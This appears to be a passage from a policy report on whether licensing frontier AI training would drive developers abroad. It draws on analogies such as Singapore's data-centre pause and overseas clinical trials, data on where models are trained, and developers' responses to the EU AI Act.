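A better test would compare Johor with a place that had similar land and power prices but was too far away to serve Singapore's customers. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of the 1,600 megawatts were due to the pause. Singapore introduced the pause because it was short of power, so without the pause it would have run into the same limit a little later, as rising prices held back growth.

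In the terms used for AI, Singapore's pause on new data centres led to displacement with almost no relocation. The companies already there did not leave. The pause applied only to new sites and made existing ones more valuable. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that after the pause, fewer than 2 percent of places in the country's data centres were vacant and prices had gone up.

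### Clinical trials abroad

Drug companies need two kinds of permission in the United States, similar to the licences to develop and deploy AI that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Before a company tests an experimental drug on people in the country, it must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. It also needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug there.

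A company can avoid the 30-day wait by running the trial abroad. In Australia, for example, most trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. The FDA accepts results from foreign trials that met its ethical and scientific standards, if its inspectors can check the data. The company still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States.

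Companies use this freedom heavily. In 2010 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 80 percent of the applications the FDA approved in the 2008 financial year included data from foreign trials, and that more than half of the trial participants were outside the US. This shows that trials can move abroad, but not that the FDA's rules pushed them there. Trials are often cheaper abroad, patients can be easier to find, and a company that wants to sell a drug in other countries has reasons to test it there.

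Europe's rules on clinical trials give a better idea of how slow permits affect an industry. From 2004, an EU directive required companies to get authorisation from national regulators before each trial. When the European Commission proposed to replace the directive in 2012, it reported that the average time needed to launch a trial had risen by 90 percent, to 152 days, and that applications had fallen by a quarter between 2007 and 2011. The added delay of about 72 days is close to the three months in the earlier example. The Commission cautioned that the directive was not the only cause, and its figures include no comparison with countries that kept their old rules.

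The requirement for approval before sale has held up much better. Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial conducted only in China. In February 2022 the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run more trials relevant to American patients, and the FDA rejected the application the next month.

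But enforcement is weaker abroad. The inspector general found that the FDA had inspected fewer than 1 percent of foreign trial sites. Drug companies still have to submit detailed trial data, because the FDA uses it to decide whether to approve a drug. A regulator that licensed the release of AI models could test a finished model itself, but it would know little about a foreign training run unless it also demanded records.

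### How closely frontier training resembles each case

| Activity | How easily it moves | Does the rule still apply at the point of sale? | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Slowly, over years | No; imports can come from dirtier factories | About 1% of value added on average, nearly 5% in the 20 costliest industries |
| Bitcoin mining | Within months | No; a bitcoin is worth the same wherever it comes from | The whole business in China |
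| New data centres in Singapore | Easily before construction, hardly at all afterwards | No; a data centre in Johor can serve customers in Singapore | The whole project for new sites, nothing for existing ones |
| Clinical trials | Easily for each new trial | Yes | Weeks or months of delay |
| Frontier training | Quickly if the developer can rent chips abroad, slowly if it has to build | Yes under most current laws; no under a licence tied only to the place of training | Small for paperwork, large for a long delay |

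A training run is far harder to move than a Bitcoin mine. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites estimates from the investment firm CoinShares that mining infrastructure costs about $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt, against $8 million to $15 million for AI. Miners can switch off when power runs short, while AI work needs a nearly constant supply. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips linked by fast networks, so it could not scatter them among small rural sites as the Chinese miners did. It would therefore be harder for a developer than for a miner to leave quickly or to stay and operate in secret.

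Developers that rent chips can move more easily than those that own data centres. They can send the work to an existing data centre abroad, much as a drug company hires a hospital in another country, if it has enough spare chips. Developers that own data centres are in a similar position to Singapore's operators. They will probably keep using the ones they have, but they can build the next one across the border. In one respect they would face more pressure to move than Singapore's operators did, because Singapore's pause left existing sites alone, whereas a training licence would apply to every new model, including those trained in data centres the developer already owned.

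Clinical trials differ from the other three cases because the home country's rule still applies at the point of sale. A drug company that tests abroad must still satisfy the FDA to sell to American patients. Chinese miners lost no customers by leaving, and Singaporean companies could go on using computers in Johor. The EU AI Act and most of the American proposals would, like the FDA's rules, still apply to a developer that trained abroad, though it might go anyway for cheaper power, as drug companies go for cheaper trials. A licence tied only to the place of training would be closer to the Bitcoin ban or the Singapore pause, except that a developer could comply and stay.

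The cost of the rule matters just as much. In the earlier example, paperwork and testing cost the developer 1 percent of its home profit. Profit and value added are different measures, but a burden of that size is closer to what the average American factory spent on pollution control than to anything the Chinese miners faced. The factory evidence suggests it would have a modest effect on where developers train. The three-month delay cost another 15 percent. That is well above the share spent on pollution control even in the 20 industries where it was most expensive, so the reassuring average for factories is little guide to the effect of a slow licence.

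The Chinese miners and the companies in Johor could also install the equipment they needed in the country they chose, which American chip controls may prevent a frontier developer from doing.

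## Where have frontier models been trained, and why there?

Frontier developers have put most of their chips in the United States, and most training runs with a known location happened there too, though developers often don't name the site. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a large data centre and estimate its power draw, but can't tell whether the chips inside are training a model, running experiments or serving customers. A developer's statement that it trained a model at a site is therefore much better evidence of where training happened than the size of the site.

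### Training runs with a known location

Some of the firmest evidence comes from OpenAI, which states in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of its Stargate project. It used the site again for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 第一财经, reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said at a briefing before the launch that the company had used more than 100,000 chips there. He was describing pretraining, the first stage of a training run. Later stages can run elsewhere, so his statement doesn't establish that the whole run took place in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days and estimates its operating cost at $500 million to $1 billion,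 assuming $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for each chip.

The most useful source for older models is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). It presents a database of about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning sites with enough specialised chips to train large models, and gives a confirmed or plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. Some matches are educated guesses, such as Iowa for GPT-4 and Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer, for a model by Mistral.

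*Data centers*, a public database from the American research group Epoch AI, includes newer sites and estimates the size of 99 AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity partly by counting its cooling units in satellite pictures, but this doesn't show which models a company trains there. One of the largest sites, at New Carlisle in Indiana, belongs to Amazon and serves Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but that alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained any particular Claude model there. Similarly, Meta's ownership of Prometheus, which TechSpot locates in New Albany, Ohio, doesn't alone show that Meta trained any particular model there.

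| Developer | Known or probable training site | Strength of the evidence | Site among the world's five largest, with power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Abilene, Texas; GPT-4 probably in Iowa | OpenAI's own statements for Abilene; an inference for Iowa | Abilene, 824 MW |
| xAI | Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee | Listed as fact by Pilz and colleagues | Colossus 2 in Memphis, 1,246 MW |
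| Anthropic | No match for the three Claude models among the 25 largest runs | None for those models | New Carlisle, Indiana, 1,037 MW |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 at several sites | Press reports | None |
| Meta | Llama 3 on one of two large Meta clusters | Reported, without a place | Prometheus in Ohio, 676 MW |
| Mistral | Mistral Large on Leonardo, Italy | An inference | None |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 on a supercomputer in China | Match found by Pilz and colleagues | None |

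Google's computing power is especially hard to locate. The company holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. But it relies heavily on chips it designs for its own use and publishes little about where it installs them. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their database contained fewer than 4 percent of those chips.

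Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 on several supercomputers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A run like that has no single location. If a licence covered only runs inside the country, a developer could dispute how much of the training had to happen there for the licence to apply, and might keep the domestic share below that threshold.

Pilz and colleagues also looked at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. They believed it owned about 30,000 Nvidia H20 chips, but left them out of their analysis because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own models, but none was among the 25 largest training runs. The only Gulf model in that group was Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Pilz and colleagues could not match it to a supercomputer. The UAE matters more to this debate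 as a possible host for American companies, including OpenAI.

### The American share of computing power

In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power recorded in Pilz and colleagues' database, and China had 15 percent. The American sites had computing power equivalent to about 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 110,000 for the Chinese sites and 50,000 for those in the European Union.

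The database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage ranged from 43 percent of Meta's H100s to none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still thought the split between countries was broadly right. They also noted that many owners rent out their supercomputers over the internet, so a chip's location doesn't reveal who uses it.

Computing power is most concentrated at the largest scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing. Thirty countries had regions with graphics chips suitable for AI. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. So the two countries had about half the regions where customers could rent such chips, but about 90 percent of the computing power in the supercomputer database.

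Newer figures cover more of the industry. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that the 86 sites then in its data centre explorer held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The explorer had 99 sites by the end of November. The five largest were all American, and the states with the most sites were Texas with 15, Ohio and Virginia with seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the equivalent of 1,475,000. Because the explorer doesn't include every data centre, these numbers don't give an updated share for each country.

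Europe has fallen far behind this scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together had less computing power than New Carlisle. They listed Italy among the countries with no major AI site known to be operating, although Mistral had probably trained a leading model there only a few years earlier.

The next generation of models may narrow the choice of sites further. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 chips. Infobae calculates that these would need about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, or roughly 780 megawatts for the chips alone. Only Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene are that large, according to Epoch AI's figures. A developer would probably have to build a new site to do the whole run in one place outside the United States. It could instead split the run among smaller foreign sites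 if it found enough spare chips.

### Power and the wait for it

The best evidence on why companies choose a site concerns electricity, and how soon they can get it matters more than its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, then changed one condition at a time. Before any changes, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime in the United States.

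| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877m |
| Opening a year late | $543m |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441m |
| No state tax incentives | $338m |
| Opening three months late | $178m |
| A moderate tariff on servers | $172m |

Delay costs so much because the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month once fully running. The paper presents its conclusions as tentative, since companies keep much of the relevant information private. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train a frontier model today.

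They estimated that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures include construction but leave out the early search for land and planning permission. Each is an average of two cases, one in which the data centre waits for the grid and one in which it starts on its own gas turbines. The Economist rounded the figures and mistakenly described them as the average delay before a data centre gets a grid connection. The American figure assumes a favourable state such as Texas, so it would be too optimistic for much of the country.

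Companies behave as though speed matters more than cost. OpenAI and its partners are building seven Stargate sites in the United States, and at least three will generate power from gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This probably saves time but makes the sites more expensive, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Amazon has faced waits of up to seven years for grid connections in parts of Europe, and one of its energy managers called the wait one of the biggest factors in its data centre decisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays*.

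Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because the German grid is congested. Differences in AI law can't explain this small displacement, because both countries apply the European Union's AI Act.

Developers have less reason to escape a licence by moving to a country where data centres take longer to open. In the earlier example, a slow licence cost a developer $1.6 billion a year. Suppose the developer avoids that by building a new 1,000-megawatt data centre in Germany instead of the United States. If the losses from delay grow in proportion to the size of the site, opening 18 months later would cost it about $8.8 billion, more than it would save in five years by avoiding the licence. Delay would not deter it from going to the UAE, where projects move about as fast as in the United States.

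A three-month wait for a training licence would probably cost a developer less than a three-month delay to a data centre. A data centre without power earns nothing, whereas a developer waiting for a licence can use its chips to serve customers or run experiments. Opponents of licensing would still be partly right to argue that, if delaying a data centre costs so much, delaying a model must be very expensive too.

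### Chips, capital and staff

Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, and they cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 percent of the initial investment. Countries that can import the best chips therefore gain no great advantage over each other, but for a country that can't, access to chips may outweigh everything else.

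China has plenty of capital, engineers and new data centres, so its 15 percent share in 2025 is probably due more to American export controls and the limits of its own chip industry than to its rules on AI. Some Chinese developers have responded by renting chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring to train on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Huawei uses its own chips at its site in Inner Mongolia.

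The United States also has an advantage in capital. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In July the European Union invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large public-private sites for AI. The EU hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors, according to Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*. The Abilene site alone cost about $31 billion, Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

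The EU's planned gigafactories are also progressing much more slowly than the Abilene site in Texas. In June 2025, when Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission was collecting expressions of interest for the gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the Commission still had not called for proposals. This delay was in a subsidy programme, so it is weak evidence of how much the AI Act deters private companies.

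There is less direct evidence about staff. Researchers don't need to live near the chips. OpenAI's headquarters, for example, are in San Francisco, about 2,000 kilometres from Abilene. American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in the records Pilz and colleagues used, which suggests much of the expertise is in American firms. This expertise probably matters more for which companies can train a frontier model than for where they put the data centre.

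### Land, tax and rules on AI

Land and building work account for a small part of the total cost, so cheap land can't make up for a long wait. India has much lower construction and labour costs than the United States, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues still ranked it lower because its projects take longer. Tax matters more, since losing typical state incentives would cost an American data centre nearly twice as much as opening three months late. Projects in several states may have similar access to power, so tax could easily determine which one a developer chooses.

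The Carnegie model doesn't include rules on AI itself, so its results can't show that such rules are unimportant. But countries under the same AI law can rank very differently in it. Germany and Finland are both subject to the AI Act, yet Germany came last of the ten countries and Finland came close behind the United States. Finland's cheap power and cool climate help to explain its rank.

Something similar is true of American states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, which isn't among the five states with the most sites on Epoch AI's list. California's frontier law, SB 53, is probably not the cause, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years before the law took effect, and had probably trained it in Iowa. Californian developers also remain subject to the law when they build in Texas.

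Regulation affects where companies build, but the best-documented cases concern permits and power connections. A training licence would impose a different kind of burden, and these cases can't show how much it would influence where developers train models.

### American projects in Finland and Canada

American companies are also planning data centres abroad. Google intends to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland, and Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, which relied partly on the BBC. President Trump has objected and threatened to tax such projects.

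These plans show that companies will build outside the United States when a site suits them, but they are weak evidence that companies are moving to escape AI regulation. Google would be investing in a country that applies the AI Act, though building there would not change its duties under the Act. Finland and Canada also did well in the Carnegie model for reasons unrelated to AI law.

The companies may also want the new sites for serving local customers rather than for training. European customers increasingly want to keep their data within Europe, and Google could serve them from a data centre in Finland while still training its models in the United States. If so, the investment would expand Google's business abroad without reducing training in the United States.

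### Local limits on data centres

Many Americans now object to data centres because of rising electricity prices, and some have persuaded their local governments to restrict them. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline counted more than ten new moratorium proposals within a month in American states including New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, as Crowell & Moring report.

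Opposition of this kind has already slowed construction. Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* cites a Data Center Watch count in which more projects were delayed or blocked in one quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined. But Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, for various reasons.

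It's too early to say whether the ballot measures have sent projects to other states or abroad. Voters approved them only weeks ago, and a new American data centre takes about two years to open after approval. Nobody can tell from a cancellation alone where the chips went, because the company might have moved to the next county, chosen another state, expanded an existing site or given up.

Moving within the country is usually easier than moving abroad, because the company keeps the same federal laws, access to chips and often customers. Lordstown, Ohio, one of the seven Stargate locations, has banned future data centres, but the ban doesn't cover the rest of Ohio, which already has seven sites on Epoch AI's list. Restrictions in Texas would matter more, because it has twice as many sites as any other state and companies value how quickly they can build there.

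The Abilene site shows that following a single project can be misleading. OpenAI planned to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft has since joined the builder, Crusoe, to develop the 900-megawatt site next door. Someone counting only withdrawals would record this as a loss for Texas, although another American company took up much of the space.

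Local limits are still useful evidence for the licensing debate because a company can escape them by going elsewhere. If many of the blocked projects reappeared in Canada or the Gulf within a year or two, that would support opponents' fears that a licence tied to the place of training would push development abroad. If they reappeared in neighbouring states, that would suggest companies prefer to stay in the country when they can, though they couldn't avoid a national licence by moving to another state.

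### Why the American lead doesn't prove that light regulation works

The United States has light AI regulation and most of the world's computing power, while Europe has stricter rules and very little computing power. But the United States was ahead before these rules existed. Pilz and colleagues trace its lead to cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68 percent of the world market in 2019. Governments owned most of the AI supercomputing power in the Pilz database that year, but by 2025 companies owned more than 80 percent of it, and most of the companies that could afford such systems were American.

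The data end in March 2025, before SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so enforcement of those laws can't have caused the pattern. Companies may have held back from Europe because they expected stricter rules, but slow grid connections, less capital and fewer large technology companies would produce the same pattern.

Other countries fit poorly with the theory that AI development moves to where regulation is lighter. Britain has no law on frontier models, yet it has only a small share of AI supercomputing. China has the second-largest share, even though it requires security assessments. Light regulation is not enough to attract frontier training, though it might help a country that already has electricity, chips and capital.

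A company that builds in Texas may be responding to political support as well as to the absence of a licensing requirement. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that Stargate's backers presented the project as a partnership with the Trump administration, intended partly to keep AI computing in the United States and to get past regulatory obstacles.

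A proper test would compare similar places before and after one of them introduced a licence. Researchers would need to know how fast data centres were growing in each place before anyone proposed the rule, since companies may react to a draft. They would also need to allow for changes in power, chip exports and tax, and to track land purchases and permits as well as working data centres. Otherwise, projects already under construction would hide the effect for about two years.

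Even a good comparison could exaggerate a rule's effect. Suppose two similar states would each have grown from 2 to 4 gigawatts, but a new rule in one pushed a half-gigawatt project to the other. They would end up with 3.5 and 4.5 gigawatts, a difference of a full gigawatt, because the same project counts once as a loss and once as a gain. Researchers could avoid this by adding a third state too far away to attract the project.

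Measuring data centres could also miss the effect. A developer might train its next model abroad and use its domestic chips to serve customers. The country's data centres would then look as busy as before, even though the training had moved. To detect this, researchers would need to know where each large training run took place, which a government could require developers to report.

The EU AI Act is more likely to affect which models developers offer in Europe and how late they release them there, so a test like this would not suit it.

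## How have developers responded to the EU AI Act?

Most leading American developers have agreed to follow the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and none is known to have stopped selling in Europe because of them. Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe or launched them there late, but they have usually blamed other European laws, mainly those on privacy and competition.

### What the rules require

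The Act calls a company a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. This is a low threshold, about the amount of computation typically used to train a model with one billion weights.

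Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Under *Article 54*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the representative must check the provider's documentation and resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

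The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to change that figure as the technology develops. California's threshold is ten times higher. The 25,000 chips that would need nearly four months to reach it would pass the European one in about 12 days. The Commission once estimated that a training run at the European threshold cost tens of millions of euros, far less than the most capable models cost to train today. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the group, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in it.

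Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

These duties do not amount to a licence, because a provider can release a model once it has notified the Commission, without waiting for an answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, even before release, and to restrict access to them. But a provider doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article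 101*. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

### Training outside the EU

These duties depend on where a model is sold, so training it abroad doesn't remove them. *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers based inside or outside the Union, but it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore train a frontier model in Paris, sell it only in the United States and owe almost none of the duties. A European developer that moved its headquarters to California but kept its European customers would keep its existing duties and also have to appoint a representative.

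The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This interpretation comes from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, so a developer could challenge it.

The Act also partly solves the problem the FDA has with foreign clinical trials. A provider's technical documentation must describe the training process, data, computing power and energy used, wherever the training took place. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, can ask to see it. The office has also opened an anonymous reporting channel for staff and contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Officials in Brussels could therefore learn about a training run in Texas,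 though they would depend largely on what the developer and its staff chose to report.

The copyright duty is the hardest to apply to training done outside the EU. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the AI Act's *Article 53* requires providers to have a policy to identify and respect those opt-outs. The article doesn't mention where training takes place, but *Recital 106*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, applies the duty regardless of where the copying happened, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards.

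Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act's copyright duties apply to training outside the EU. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and a country's copyright law normally covers only copying done there. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes Recital 106 as a guard against regulatory arbitrage and places it at the centre of the dispute. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) points out that the only duty the recital explicitly extends to foreign training is the duty to have a copyright policy. A provider that ignored European opt-outs while training in Texas might therefore break the AI Act without infringing anyone's European copyright, in which case the Commission could fine it but an author might have no claim.

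### Comply everywhere, adapt or withhold

A developer that wants to obey the law can build one model that meets the European rules and sell it everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or keep the model out of Europe.

The cost of making a separate European version of a model depends on the rule. A rule about training data might require a separate training run, and the run for GPT-6 Astra probably cost at least $500 million. Labeling generated pictures or filtering answers in only one region is cheap. Documentation costs about the same no matter how many countries a developer sells in.

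Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", sets out five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The EU must have a market too valuable for companies to give up, the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and the will to make them stricter than those of other countries. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to keep separate versions of their products.

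Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied similar conditions to the draft AI Act and expected at least some of its rules to spread in this way. In their account, much depends on how early in development a company has to split its product into two versions. An early split, such as using different training data, duplicates much of the work, so the company would rather build one compliant model. A late split, such as adding a notice for European users, costs little. They wrote before the EU had agreed on its rules for general-purpose models.

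Writing after the Act passed, Lancieri and colleagues thought a Brussels effect was unlikely in the short to medium term because governments treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and geopolitical competition. As an example of a real Brussels effect, they cited Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them.

The AI Act meets several of Bradford's conditions. Europe's consumers are not going to move, and CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. But the EU has little experience of enforcing them, and companies can treat Europe separately without building a second model, by blocking European users from an online service, excluding them in a licence or launching later in Europe.

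A developer has most reason to keep a product out of Europe when the product earns little there. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. It spends €50 million a year on compliance and still sees a 10% chance each year of the maximum fine. The rules then cost it an expected €110 million a year. The developer will stay if it makes €1 billion a year in Europe, but if the costs all come from one product that makes only €20 million there, it will withhold that product. A model that a developer gives away could easily earn too little in Europe to justify the costs, even if many Europeans wanted it.

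### Who signed the code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus one company that had signed only one chapter.

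Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So has OpenAI, whose chief executive suggested in 2023 that it might leave the EU. No major Chinese developer has signed the code.

Elon Musk's xAI was the only company to sign just one chapter of the code. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that it accepted the chapter on safety and security. According to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other requirements in the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were "an over-reach". The chapter xAI accepted contains the rules closest to a frontier safety licence.

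Meta refused the whole code on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. It argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong course. Meta did not leave Europe, but it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code will face stricter checks. In July 2026 Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports.

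A company that plans to stay in Europe has good reason to sign the code of practice even if it dislikes the duties behind it, so the signatures don't show that the rules are a light burden. Those duties are compulsory whether or not a company signs, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

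The signatures also do not prove a Brussels effect. CSIS notes that 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, a month before the AI Act became law. Under those commitments, as under the EU code and the American state laws, developers are expected to publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce them. A company that now does this worldwide may be doing what it had already promised. OpenAI's request that California accept a signature on the EU code as compliance with state law is better evidence of European influence, because it shows a company wants to reuse its European paperwork at home.

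### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Apple and Meta have kept new AI models out of Europe or released them there late, and Lancieri and colleagues note that the companies blamed legal uncertainty. The AI Act may have contributed to that uncertainty, but in most of the well-known cases the company or the regulator pointed to another law.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Stated cause |
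|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after Google opened it to most of the world | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Postponed in June 2024; a text version arrived in March 2025 | The Irish regulator's request that Meta delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Held back in June 2024; reached European iPhones in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
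| Llama 3.2 image models and Llama 4 | Meta's licence terms exclude people and companies based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | The US government blocked access for non-US citizens in June 2026 | An American export control directive |

Meta's licences for Llama, a family of models with downloadable weights, look most like a response to the AI Act. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 image models and later Llama 4 gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on the models.

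The details point to privacy law instead. In the same month as its announcement, Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, a text-only model, and offered it to Europeans even though its training compute was nearly four times the Act's 10^25 threshold. The Llama 3.2 image models that Meta withheld two months later were much smaller. If Meta had mainly been worried about the duties for the most capable models, it would have had more reason to withhold the large one. Axios reported at the time that Meta's problem was how to train on data from European users without breaking privacy law.

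The timing also makes it less likely that the AI Act was the main reason Meta excluded Europe from Llama 4. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, four months after Llama 4 came out, and providers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. Meta may still have been preparing for those duties. It also gave up little revenue by excluding Europe, because most users paid nothing for Llama.

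CSIS reports that the directive of 12 June covered everyone who was not a US citizen, so Europeans would have lost access to Mythos and Fable whatever rules the EU had made.

It is harder to find out which other 2026 models reached Europe late. The Commission declined to comment when a journalist asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). No developer is known to have withheld a frontier model from Europe this year and named the AI Act's model rules as the reason. But companies seldom explain their launch schedules, so some may have delayed releases because of the rules without saying so.

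Meta's position is again the most complicated. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. A month later, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same decision about a newer model, Muse Wonder, would determine how Meta filed in Europe. Meta has since released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, and plans to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

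A provider that releases a model's weights openly can be exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Meta would therefore have the full duties for a frontier model whether or not it released the weights. The Act gives a developer no incentive to open its best model and only a small incentive to open a weaker one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

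Developers risked little by not fully complying in the first year, because the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026 and had promised to treat signatories that were still catching up as acting in good faith. The EU kept that date but postponed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

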